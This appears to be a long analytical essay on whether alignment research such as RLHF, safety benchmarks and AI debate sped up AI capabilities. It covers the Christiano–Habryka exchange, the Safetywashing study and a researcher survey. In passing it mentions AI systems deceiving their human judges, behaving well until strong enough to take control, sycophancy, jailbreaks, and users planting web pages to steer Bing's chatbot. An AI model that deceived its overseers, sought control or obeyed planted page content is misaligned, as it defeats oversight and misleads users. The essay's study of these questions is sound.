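Here X is the amount of safety progress that would make up for one unit of acceleration. He gave the example of two projects, and measured both kinds of progress in units that take similar labour to achieve. One project produces one unit of safety progress and no capability gain, while the other produces ten units of safety progress and one unit of capability gain. Hendrycks's rule selects the cautious project. Under Christiano's formula the choice depends on X. If one unit of capability gain brings dangerous AI one month closer, the scores are:

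| Safety progress needed to make up for one month (X) | Cautious project | Mixed project | Choice under Christiano's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8 | Mixed |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 15 | 1 | −5 | Cautious |

If X is 2, following Hendrycks's rule gives up seven units of value, but if X is 15, the mixed project does more harm than good. Neither man gave a figure for X. Christiano complained that he had not seen even a reasonable rough calculation to support so much concern about capability gains, which he expected to be small. He guessed that if a tenth of researchers worked on safety and ignored capability gains entirely, they would speed up AI by less than 1%.

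The same example illustrates Hendrycks's worry about biased judgement. Suppose X is 3 and the people planning the mixed project expect the ten units of safety and one month of acceleration, for a value of 10 − 3 = 7. If the project actually yields four units of safety and two months of acceleration, its value is 4 − 6 = −2, and they should have chosen the cautious project. Honest mistakes could overstate or understate a project's value, but Hendrycks expected mistakes to favour the projects that companies wanted to fund anyway.

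Soares's model causes a different problem for the formula, because X is not fixed in the model. If AGI is 26 years away and the work takes 25 years, losing one year does no harm, but losing a second means the work won't be finished in time. A researcher would have to know how much time was left before estimating the harm of losing any of it.

Christiano also argued that Hendrycks's preferred topics had side effects. Unreliable systems are hard to use in many products, so robustness research that works in practice will make AI more valuable. Confident false statements kept companies such as Google from releasing language models in many applications, so research on honesty could have a large commercial effect. He expected the same of interpretability research if it explained what models were really doing. He thought much useful safety work would make AI more useful because it would solve problems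 that people already have.

Hendrycks replied that he meant general capabilities, not everything that adds to a product's value. General capabilities can be measured, and he considered them a dominant factor in AI development. Training an image classifier to resist inputs designed to fool it, for example, lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures. If such training ever became the best way to raise accuracy, he said, capabilities researchers would adopt it and safety researchers should move on to something else. He could not think of a leading model that owed its accuracy to interpretability research.

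This defence fits poorly with his example against RLHF. He had argued that an alignment team's work on InstructGPT brought ChatGPT forward, made Google more competitive and drew billions of dollars into AI. Those are commercial effects, which he had set aside when Christiano raised them about honesty and robustness. Investors respond to useful products whether or not the improvement is on his list of general capabilities, which weakens the possible reply that helpfulness is on that list and honesty is not.

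The two were closer on research that deliberately builds larger or more capable models to study their safety sooner. Christiano had more sympathy for a rule against this, though he thought the question was complicated. Such work raises capabilities more because that is its purpose, and most of the safety research can wait until such models exist. By contrast, a rule against every project with capability side effects would prevent useful work from ever getting done.

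### Measuring whether safety benchmarks track capabilities

Hendrycks, who directs the non-profit Center for AI Safety, later helped test how far the field's measures of safety could be separated from capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study from the center, compared scores on safety benchmarks with scores on ordinary tests of ability. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as safety progress, whether on purpose or not.

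They began with the results of 26 chat models on twelve capabilities benchmarks covering mathematics, medical questions, common sense and similar subjects. After putting the results on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varies most from model to model. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capabilities score. They then ranked the models by that score and by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated rankings about 0%, and opposite rankings −100%.

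For comparison, the capabilities benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. In these results, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model:

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% |
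| Hard science questions, for research on supervising strong models | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Understanding long passages, for the same research | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Resisting prompts that people wrote to get around safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
| Behaving well in text-based adventure games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
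| Not repeating the user's preferred answer back | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help with biological weapons | WMDP, biosecurity questions | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks in the study correlated closely with capabilities. These included the human preference benchmarks, which supports Hendrycks's claim that people prefer smarter models. Scores on the preference benchmarks also rose with the amount of computation used in training. A company could therefore improve its "alignment" score by training a larger model, without doing any work specifically on safety.

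Other results went against Hendrycks's earlier advice. He had recommended machine ethics as an alternative to preference learning and had led the creation of the ETHICS benchmark, but ETHICS tracked capabilities more closely than either preference benchmark did. Ren and colleagues suggested that ETHICS tests whether a model knows what is right, while MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure how it behaves. Robustness results were also mixed. Resistance to jailbreaks had low or negative correlations with capabilities, but some older tests that use difficult or altered text had high ones. The researchers concluded that it is hard to tell in advance which safety problems are separate from capabilities. This supports the demand for measurement but weakens any list of safe topics drawn up beforehand.

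Even the choice of formula can decide the result, as the tests of calibration showed. One common measure, the Brier score, gives a penalty that is the sum of two parts:

Brier penalty = average of (p − c)² + average of p(1 − p)

Here c is the model's stated confidence and p is how often it is right when it states that confidence. A model that gives a confidence of 60% and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as is one that gives 90% and is right 90% of the time. The first part of the penalty is zero for both, but the second part is 0.24 for the less accurate model and 0.09 for the more accurate one. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1% for a measure based only on the first part. A safety team that reported Brier scores for successive models could therefore claim better calibration when the models had only become more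 accurate.

The study leaves the worry about capability externalities mostly untested. It shows that more capable models score better on many safety benchmarks, whereas Hendrycks and Woodside had feared that research meant to improve safety would make models more capable. A strong correlation between preference scores and capability across 26 models does not show that preference training raises any one model's capabilities. To test that, a researcher has to apply a safety method to one model and compare its capabilities before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika had proposed and as Ouyang and colleagues had already done for InstructGPT.

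Ren and colleagues knew that researchers could hold the model constant when testing a safety method, but they didn't trust this as a safeguard because researchers had stopped following similar norms once a benchmark became popular. They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capabilities, and that safety researchers concentrate on problems that won't be solved just by making models larger. They were particularly critical of research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors, much of which they described as capabilities research under a new name.

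### What alignment researchers thought in 2024

In early 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers. Most rejected a strict ban on safety research that raises general capabilities, according to the company's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. AE Studio found nearly all of the researchers through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and donated $40 to charity for each response from a researcher with current grant funding. Participants rated statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement, then predicted how the whole community would answer.

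About 70% of participants disagreed, somewhat or strongly, that people should not do alignment research if it might also advance capabilities. About 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals. Participants had expected their colleagues to be much more hostile to capabilities work than those colleagues were. Many researchers may therefore have believed they were breaking a norm that most of their colleagues did not hold.

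More than 60% of the same people supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development. AE Studio took the two results together to mean that researchers thought capabilities were advancing so fast that alignment work would add little to the pace, which was close to Christiano's position. But the survey did not collect their reasons. Someone could also reject the ban because the safety benefits seemed worth a considerable acceleration, or because almost any useful research has some chance of advancing capabilities.

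That last possibility matters for judging Hendrycks's proposal. He had asked researchers to minimize and measure capability gains, and he and Woodside had acknowledged that a gain might one day be worth accepting. A researcher could agree with all this and still reject a ban on anything with "some probability" of helping capabilities. Two participants also told AE Studio that they found these questions unclear.

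The sample is another reason for caution. One commenter, who found the survey long and quit partway through, suspected that the people who finished it were more junior and less involved in the field. AE Studio replied that about 80% of the sample had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and the participants included people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The survey therefore reached working researchers, but those who chose to answer may have had different views from those who did not.

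AE Studio used the results to argue for the opposite of Hendrycks's rule. In a September 2024 essay, *The case for a negative alignment tax*, the company proposed that researchers look for methods that make models both safer and more capable. It argued that competition was pushing developers towards more capable AI whatever safety researchers did, so developers would adopt a method they needed to compete without appeals to their conscience. RLHF was the essay's main example. Laboratories that seemed to care little about alignment had adopted it because it improved their models, and OpenAI had already claimed that process supervision had a negative alignment tax. The company still opposed pressing ahead with capabilities while no robust method of this kind existed.

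Readers objected that RLHF combines training for helpfulness with training for harmlessness, since the people who judge answers usually reward both. One commenter doubted that a developer would lose any capability by telling the judges to reward helpfulness alone. If the commenter was right, training models to refuse still puts developers at a disadvantage, and competition gives them a reason to keep only the helpfulness training. Anthropic had already separated the two by training models only to be helpful. AE Studio answered that RLHF changed far more about a model than its willingness to refuse.

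Another reader pointed out that alignment research could make AI more useful on average but still leave a safe form of very powerful AI harder to build than a dangerous one. The company accepted the distinction and said it was hoping for methods strong enough to make the safe form easier to build.

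## Paul Christiano's defence of RLHF research and the estimates of how much it sped AI up

Paul Christiano, who led much of OpenAI's early work on RLHF, published an essay defending that work on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT's release. In the comments, he and Oliver Habryka argued about how much the work had sped up AI progress. Their estimates ranged from a few days to about four months, partly because they were measuring different things and partly because they disagreed about how a successful product affects investment.

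### What Christiano thought the research achieved

Christiano had believed since 2015 that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to train it to take actions that people rated highly, based on how much they expected to like the consequences. He expected simple versions of this to run into problems, because people cannot easily evaluate the consequences of complicated actions and a system might behave well only until it was strong enough to take control. But most machine-learning researchers he spoke to before 2017 thought human judgements were too expensive to train a model on, so they had no interest in how such training might eventually fail. He worked on RLHF to show that it was practical and to get people working on the deeper problems.

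Christiano mainly argued that researchers can't do much about hard alignment problems until somebody has built the basic solutions. A warning in 2016 that RLHF would fail once models learned to deceive the people judging them would have been about a speculative fault in a system nobody had built. Existing models already misbehaved in many ordinary ways unrelated to deception. Once RLHF exists, researchers can look for the fault and study it. Christiano added that much of the earlier alignment work had addressed problems that RLHF solves, and was needed only if RLHF required an impractical amount of feedback. The discovery that RLHF needed less feedback than that helped researchers choose better problems.

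He also pointed out, as Cotra had, that debate and recursive reward modelling build on RLHF. Building RLHF gave safety researchers practice in turning a theory into a working system. He disagreed with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who often dismissed alignment plans as too complicated to work. Christiano thought that some of those plans were not much more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the judges, and that engineers get complicated things to work by taking small steps. If alignment researchers avoided everything that made AI useful, they might do no engineering at all, and none of them would know how to implement a later proposal.

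Some critics said RLHF hides a model's problems without fixing them. Christiano answered that researchers can still train models without it, and that a company unable to use RLHF would try other superficial fixes before it looked for a deep one. He admitted that it would be a powerful objection if training on human judgement could never produce safe systems, because most of the benefits he claimed for RLHF would then not be real.

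Christiano did not regard all RLHF work as alignment work, and he wanted each project to come with an argument that it addressed an important failure. He was keen on research into getting correct answers from models in fields where people can't easily check them, making rare failures much rarer, and handling cases where a model seems to know something it isn't telling its users. He also wanted researchers to create small, controlled examples of a model acting against its overseers. By this standard, using RLHF merely to make a chatbot more pleasant would not count as safety research.

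By Christiano's account, his team refined its summarisation work until it seemed ready for production, and some members then began applying it to OpenAI's products. Ryan Lowe came to lead that effort, which became a separate team and produced InstructGPT. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to work on theory.

### Why he thought the acceleration was small

Christiano wrote that RLHF was "just not that important to the bottom line right now". He thought that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that simpler techniques could fix many of the obvious problems. He expected RLHF to matter more to companies as models improved, but by then they would have a strong incentive to develop it themselves. On this view, safety researchers got the method early, while it was worth little to companies.

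He also expected safety researchers in general to have little effect on the pace of AI, since they were a small part of the field and weren't trying to speed it up. So he guessed, in the exchange with Hendrycks, that they would speed it up by less than 1%. He thought that even 10% more people working directly on capabilities would speed up progress by only about 3%, because researchers duplicate one another's work and progress also depends on computing power.

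One commenter there doubted that safety researchers were typical. It seemed to the commenter that people worried about AI had produced some of the field's most valuable ideas, and the prime example was Christiano's early work on human feedback. Christiano replied that the field consistently overrated clever ideas compared with simply paying for larger models. He considered RLHF an unclever approach, because it takes a large network and trains it on what its developers care about. But the estimate of 1% is an average for all safety researchers, so it can't settle the case of RLHF, which critics had singled out as exceptional. Christiano allowed in his essay that the details of a particular case could overturn his general expectation.

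Christiano had a more basic objection to slowing AI down by leaving it bad at doing what people want. He compared this strategy to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters reject new ones. That might keep taxes low, but it would make existing taxes do more damage.

### The overhang argument

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would create an overhang, meaning existing capability that people haven't yet used or noticed. Without RLHF, people would keep underestimating language models, and progress would be slower for a while. Once they found out what the models could do, investors and researchers would rush into the field all at once. He also thought it much better for the first AI systems that could transform society to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because developers who are already spending heavily have less room for a sudden increase.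 He expected most of the effective safety work to happen once researchers had systems that were close to being dangerous, so he cared more about slow progress at that stage than in the early years.

For someone who cares mainly about how many years the public is paying attention before dangerous systems arrive, avoiding RLHF helps only if it delays those systems by more than it delays public awareness. Suppose, using invented dates, that with RLHF the public notices what language models can do in year 5 and dangerous systems arrive in year 15, which leaves ten years of attention. If avoiding RLHF delays awareness to year 7 and danger to year 16, danger arrives a year later but there are only nine years of attention. If danger is instead delayed to year 18, there are eleven. Christiano thought overhangs would cancel most of the benefit of delay, but he did not estimate when public awareness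 or dangerous systems would arrive.

One reader answered that people could notice the overhang and decide together not to rush. That would work if companies and governments could agree, which Christiano didn't expect them to do easily. In a December 2022 discussion with Gabriel Alfour, which the AI safety company Conjecture published, he said political and institutional obstacles made it hard to slow AI down for more than a year or two.

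*What just happened?*, a 2026 retrospective by a researcher who had worked at DeepMind and then OpenAI, contains a much harsher criticism. The writer argues that technical progress takes time, so work done earlier lets people do more later. If AI increasingly helps to improve AI, as Christiano himself expected, the effects of an early push compound. The writer also complains that safety researchers used overhangs to justify speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back, an assumption that fails once people have found reasons to speed up every input.

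The shortage of chips was the main remaining candidate. According to the retrospective, AI investment made up 39% of US economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, and the money was going into expanding the supply of hardware. These figures are evidence against the expectation that early investment would leave less room for growth later. They can't show whether a rush that started two years later would have been even more abrupt, and the writer concedes that a defender can always imagine a worse alternative. It would be fairer to call the argument untested than refuted.

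### Habryka's reply

Habryka wrote that he was "very confused" by Christiano's claim that RLHF had little commercial importance, because he thought RLHF was nearly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He guessed that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF.

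He didn't accept that other companies would soon have done the same. A year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, he wrote, and Anthropic was the only other capabilities laboratory with its own RLHF system. He largely discounted Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. The gap was actually nearly two and a half years, which helps his case. He overlooked DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, but it fits his argument too. *What just happened?* recounts that Geoffrey Irving led the work on Sparrow after moving to DeepMind from OpenAI, where he had run the first project to apply RLHF to language models. All three laboratories therefore got RLHF from the same small group of people. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, also later recalled expecting the method to fail because it seemed too easy.

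Christiano's counterexample was John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3's success. Christiano thought Schulman would obviously have done RLHF or something equally good. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, introducing an interview with Schulman, also credited him with leading the creation of ChatGPT and named him as an author of PPO, the reinforcement-learning algorithm that OpenAI used for RLHF. Schulman therefore had the expertise to do RLHF.

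Habryka did not find this convincing, because Schulman cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had forcefully warned him about its commercial effect. Christiano doubted that he would have dropped it, and said that Schulman wanted to make useful things. *What just happened?* supports Habryka's claim that Schulman cared about safety. Its writer remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT, a model that could search the web, as an alignment project, on the grounds that looking things up would make a model more honest. Several alignment researchers joined him, and ChatGPT used much of WebGPT's code. Schulman's work is therefore weak evidence of what a company with no interest in safety would have done, although his expertise makes it hard to believe that RLHF would have taken many more years.

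Habryka said he had been telling people for two years that RLHF would remove an obstacle to selling language models. They had answered that if this were true, more capabilities researchers would already be working on it. He remembered Christiano giving that answer but said his memory might be wrong. Christiano, however, said he had always thought somebody would develop RLHF, and that his team did so before it mattered much commercially. If Habryka's memory is right, some RLHF researchers were warned before ChatGPT that RLHF would help companies sell language models, and they dismissed the warning because not many capabilities researchers were working on it yet.

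### What made ChatGPT succeed

The disagreement about money depended on what OpenAI could have released without RLHF. Christiano thought a chatbot trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect to ChatGPT. He gave more credit to OpenAI's decisions to design ChatGPT for conversation with ordinary users and to make it easy to try. People also hadn't noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3, or even how good GPT-3 was. He thought ChatGPT made them notice, and that GPT-4 would have done so soon afterwards.

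Habryka doubted that imitation would have been good enough. He thought it would be much harder to write suitable training conversations, and harder still to use them to control details of the model's behaviour, such as whether it made controversial statements. Companies had withdrawn or abandoned earlier chatbots over that kind of problem.

Two OpenAI models allow a rough comparison. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 to imitate answers that human reviewers had rated highly, and used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, which came out days before ChatGPT. Christiano had seen side-by-side comparisons in which the improvement was real but modest. Commenters pointed out that OpenAI might also have changed other things, including the pretraining data. The comparison is also a weak measure of what safety research contributed, because text-davinci-002 had learned from human ratings too. At most, it can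 show what reinforcement learning adds once a company is already collecting people's judgements.

The InstructGPT experiment was a cleaner comparison. Its labellers preferred RLHF outputs to imitation outputs about three times in four, a larger advantage than "nearly as well" suggests.

But average quality may be the wrong measure. One commenter suspected that RLHF improved good answers only slightly but did much more to prevent bad ones, and that companies decide what to release mainly based on the bad ones. Another made a similar point about large companies that worry about their reputation. A test on ordinary questions reveals little about how a chatbot will respond when thousands of people try to make it say something outrageous.

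Microsoft seemed to provide such a test in February 2023, when it released a chatbot for its search engine Bing. The chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, soon produced hostile and bizarre replies. The writer Gwern Branwen guessed that Microsoft had trained it for a few months without RLHF. Habryka took this as evidence that RLHF made the difference between a chatbot a company could sell and one it couldn't. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Sydney repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early 2022 chatbot LaMDA did not, even though they hadn't gone through RLHF either. Sydney could also search the web, so users could plant pages that influenced its answers.

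Habryka accepted that poor training data might be the cause, but offered to bet that Microsoft would not fix the problem with more imitation alone. *What just happened?* also cites Sydney in his favour and states as fact that Sydney lacked RLHF. In the 2023 discussion this was only Branwen's guess. Even if Branwen was right, a single badly made product would be weak evidence.

The convenient interface mattered, but one user who had tried to get text-davinci-002 to hold interesting conversations found ChatGPT much better at it on the day of its release. Others suggested that ChatGPT could simply keep track of a longer conversation. Anthropic had trained a very similar assistant with RLHF well before ChatGPT and kept it for research, although, according to Christiano, it believed that demonstrations would help it raise money. That assistant caused almost no excitement, so RLHF alone was not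 enough to start an investment boom. Christiano thought critics should object to laboratories that generate hype rather than to the research. Habryka could reply that OpenAI would not have dared to offer the public a model that behaved like Sydney. The evidence suggests that RLHF made a chatbot much safer to release, and that OpenAI's decision to offer it free to everyone made the release a worldwide event.

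### From $10 billion to a number of weeks

Christiano at first called the figure of $10 billion totally unreasonable. Many things had influenced investment in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, Google's decisions and the surprising success of the neural-network design behind GPT-3. He objected that if each of these received credit as generously as ChatGPT, the total would far exceed all the variation in investment.

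It turned out that Habryka was using a very broad definition of AI investment. He guessed that the total for 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, including spending inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the amount might vary by half from year to year, and that half of this variation depended on which products succeeded. That gives:

$200 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $50 billion

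$500 billion × 0.5 × 0.5 = $125 billion

ChatGPT's $10 billion would then be 8% to 20% of the variation due to products, which he considered reasonable for by far the most successful AI product to date. He raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half when he learned of an estimate that it had reached 100 million monthly users in January.

Christiano also withdrew part of his objection, because independent influences partly cancel. If 100 unrelated factors each move investment up or down by $10 billion, the typical movement in the total is √(100 × 10²) = 100, or $100 billion. Many factors can therefore each have a $10 billion effect without contradiction.

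Another commenter thought Habryka's total was too high. The commenter calculated that if four large technology companies each invested $50 billion, each would have to hire about 55,000 people for AI, when their whole workforces were only around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed that the large companies would spend about $50 billion in total. Adding Habryka's $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations gives $150 billion, and ChatGPT's share of that is about 7%. With Habryka's own totals, its share is between 2% and 5%. Christiano was happy to accept 2–5%, so he and Habryka no longer disagreed much about the amount of money.

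They still disagreed about how much time the money saved. If progress rises in proportion to investment, 2–5% more money for one year produces 1 to 2.6 extra weeks of progress. Christiano expected less, guessing that the increase would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, or less than one week if it lasted only a year. The lower guess is consistent with his view that 10% more researchers would produce only about 3% more progress. At that ratio, a 2–5% increase in resources speeds up progress by 0.6–1.5%, or two to six days over a year. Including ChatGPT's other effects, he thought OpenAI could have delayed AGI by one to four weeks by not releasing it.

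Habryka estimated that ChatGPT had brought AGI eight to sixteen weeks closer. He thought the new money would be three to five times as effective as ordinary AI investment because much of it would go to companies trying to build AGI. Multiplying Christiano's estimate of one to two weeks by that factor gives three to ten weeks. The rest of Habryka's estimate came from a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

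| Who made the estimate | What it measures | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | A 2–5% rise in AI investment | 1–2 weeks, or under 1 week if the rise lasts one year |
| Christiano | Releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | Releasing ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| Christiano | His own work on RLHF and early language models, 2017–2020 | A few days |

Most of these figures describe a product, while critics of RLHF research need to know the effect of the research. Getting from one to the other takes two more steps:

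effect of the research = effect of ChatGPT × share due to RLHF × share that others would not have supplied in time

Habryka attributed half or more of ChatGPT's effect to RLHF. If nobody else would have supplied RLHF in time, his estimate of eight to sixteen weeks becomes at least four to eight weeks. Christiano thought that RLHF's share of the effect was small, and that the share of RLHF's contribution nobody else would have supplied in time was also small, but he gave no number for either. If RLHF accounted for a fifth of the effect, and other people would have supplied half of that in time, his estimate of one to four weeks falls to one to three days. The results are far apart because smaller differences at each step multiply.

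The estimate in the last row of the table comes from a footnote that Christiano added to his essay long afterwards, because readers had understood it in very different ways. His wild guess was that he had been among the top 100 people speeding up AI from 2017 to 2020, but not among the top ten, and that he had accelerated progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years. Over four years, 0.3% comes to a little over four days. He acknowledged that this was in some sense a big acceleration for one person, and that it was wrong to dismiss it as unimportant, but he didn't think it had done much harm. Few people were working to reduce the risks of AI in 2018, so losing a week then meant losing little safety research, and he thought it might even be good for the public to wake up to AI a week earlier.

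In his discussion with Alfour, Christiano had guessed that concern about AI would delay its development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario where AI was heading for disaster. Habryka's estimated speed-up of eight to sixteen weeks would cancel about three fifths of the shorter delay, while Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks would cancel much less. If ChatGPT also raised enough concern to lengthen a delay of one to two years by a tenth, it would add five to ten weeks, more than Christiano thought it had taken away.

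Habryka expected the opposite effect on politics. He thought regulation would become much harder once Google and Microsoft were both committed to AI, and he trusted those companies less than the existing AGI labs. Someone replied that large companies often welcome rules that burden smaller competitors, and that sudden breakthroughs might turn the public against rapid progress. Nobody tried to estimate these effects, although any of them could be larger than the few weeks in dispute.

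### "It would have happened anyway"

Another commenter thought Christiano's defence undermined itself. Either other people would have developed RLHF anyway, and his work had made no difference, good or bad, or they wouldn't have, and he was responsible for the harm. Habryka similarly objected that RLHF researchers could hardly excuse the side effects of their work by calling it inevitable, since they had previously told him it might well not happen without them.

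Christiano replied that "doing things sooner matters a lot", and that this is the main effect anyone has in most of science and engineering. He argued that by the commenter's reasoning, scaling up language models would make no difference to AGI either, because people would have done it eventually for other reasons. He also rejected the second half of the dilemma, saying that if his work did have a harmful side effect, he would still have to compare it with the benefits.

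He was right about this, but his answer also applies to the harm. If safety researchers brought RLHF forward by two years, companies got two extra years of better products and safety researchers got two extra years to build on the method. The work did good overall only if the safety researchers made better use of that time than the companies did. Christiano said the purpose of starting early had been to get RLHF working sooner so that his team could start on the next thing.

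The work Christiano planned to do after RLHF took much longer than he expected. He had thought that debate and methods that break a hard question into smaller ones would start producing interesting results on models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3. He later judged that they needed models about a hundred times as large. Most of the follow-up work did not go well on GPT-3 either. Christiano called this the most compelling argument he knew against the value of his research, because safety researchers could have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and worked in the meantime on approaches that suited smaller models.

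I find this admission more damaging to his case than Habryka's $10 billion figure, because the lead over industry was the main benefit of his research. Researchers still benefited from observing how RLHF failed in practice and learning how to run such projects. But they could make little use of the head start for the more ambitious methods that had justified it, while companies could sell better chatbots immediately.

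### Nielsen's criticism

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, admired the honesty of Christiano's essay but thought Christiano was "only partially facing up" to how much his work would hasten dangerous systems. Nielsen called practical alignment work "extremely accelerationist" because it makes AI more attractive to customers, more profitable for investors and more acceptable to governments, and gives other developers a more reliable system to build on. He compared this work to the mechanism that controls when a nuclear bomb explodes. He argued that without that mechanism there would be no nuclear threat, because nobody would build bombs that went off at random.

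Nielsen's evidence was a comparison with Tay, an earlier Microsoft chatbot that users could easily get to do terrible things. If ChatGPT had behaved like Tay, he wrote, newspapers would still be giving AI only minor mentions on their inside pages. That is probably true, but it doesn't answer Christiano, who had compared ChatGPT with a model that imitated good conversations. OpenAI could have released something better than Tay even without RLHF. Nielsen gave no estimate in weeks or dollars, so his criticism adds nothing to what Habryka and Christiano had said about the size of the effect.

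He was also less certain about what to do than his language suggests. He thought that people learn fastest from practical work on real systems, and that safe AI may be impossible without it. He described himself as torn between doing such work and avoiding it.

By 2025 Nielsen had become more critical. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argued that the main danger of superintelligent AI is that it will help people discover destructive technologies, whether or not anyone loses control of it. In his view, alignment does little about this danger, because armies, criminals and careless developers can adapt the same techniques to their own purposes. In a postscript that June, he returned to Christiano's essay and said that RLHF had played a crucial role in ChatGPT's launch, which helped start a furious race. He expected the pattern to repeat, with each improvement in alignment making a more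 powerful generation of systems acceptable to the public. He believed that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hoped he was wrong.

Nielsen also used the idea of an overhang, but reached the opposite conclusion to Christiano. Christiano had feared that if nobody made models useful, people would fail to notice what they could do. Nielsen feared that well-behaved products would hide a growing set of dangerous capabilities, which institutions would be too slow to deal with. Both effects are possible, since a polite chatbot can reveal some of a model's abilities while hiding others. Nielsen's argument also matters for the estimates of acceleration, because if alignment doesn't reduce the main danger, there is little benefit to weigh against even a few days of acceleration.

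### Larger models and reasoning

The estimates mostly left out the possibility that research on human feedback sped AI up by giving OpenAI a reason to train larger models. *What just happened?* cites two books on this. In one, Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and later Anthropic's chief executive, says he wanted a language model strong enough for people to give it feedback and discuss human values with it. In the other, Irving recalls that his team struggled to get language models to follow instructions and decided to make the models stronger. Amodei later led the training of GPT-3.

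Christiano thought the strongest criticism of safety researchers was their role in training language models, particularly GPT-3. He treated this as separate from RLHF because people who cared about safety had deliberately set out to advance capabilities. According to the retrospective, he had opposed this strategy inside OpenAI. In his footnote, he counts his own part in early language-model training but not his colleagues'. If they scaled up GPT-3 partly because they wanted a model that could learn from feedback, then some of GPT-3's effect on the pace of AI should be attributed to feedback research, and an estimate of a few days is too low for the programme as a whole.

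Christiano and Habryka hardly discussed reasoning. Christiano wrote that RLHF did not appear to increase the capabilities most relevant to risk, and affected them only indirectly by making AI more useful. Habryka disputed the claim about usefulness but not the one about capabilities, so their calculations dealt with customers, investors and competition between companies. Neither estimated what would happen if developers used reinforcement learning to make language models better at solving problems.

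## Critique models and AI feedback: help for human judges that also trains better models

Christiano hoped to build on RLHF with methods in which AI systems help people judge other AI systems. These methods could also make models better at solving problems.

Plain RLHF can reward only what people notice. If a reviewer misses a bug in a program and rates it highly, training makes that kind of bug more common. If a critique model points out the bug, the reviewer can correct the rating. This improves the review but not the model that wrote the program. That model improves when the developer trains it on the corrected ratings, because programs with hidden bugs stop earning high scores. The developer can also use the ratings without training, by generating several programs and keeping the one rated highest.

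A model that can find flaws can also correct its own answers or replace the human reviewer. Safety researchers tried all of these uses between 2018 and 2024, and their papers differ in how they treated the effect on capabilities.

### Debate and the accuracy of the judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI systems answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a person judges which system gave the most true, useful information. If one system recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali, the first might object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second might reply that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare everything about the two places. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting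 a lie.

Their example of counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could settle a large question. Suppose a debater states how many primes there are below a million and how many lie in the lower half. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must also be wrong, and the opponent picks that half. They repeat this until, after about twenty rounds, a single number is left and the judge only has to test whether it is prime.

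The experiment in the paper used pictures of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that had learned to recognise digits from a few pixels. The debaters saw the whole picture, one argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels. The judge's accuracy depended on who chose the pixels and on whether the liar had to name a false digit in advance:

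| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its story | Debate, liar must commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

In an online discussion after the release of GPT-4, one participant cited this result as evidence that alignment techniques also raise capabilities, since debate had made image classification more accurate. The experiment is only weak evidence for that, because the judge network didn't learn anything during the debates. The debaters were a search program that could see the whole image, and the experimenters gave one side the correct digit. The higher accuracy therefore measured how much of the debaters' information reached the judge. Producing a more capable model would have required training one on the results. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) mentions a follow-up that did use debate to train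 an image classifier, and suggests that debate might compete with other problem-solving methods on a wider range of tasks.

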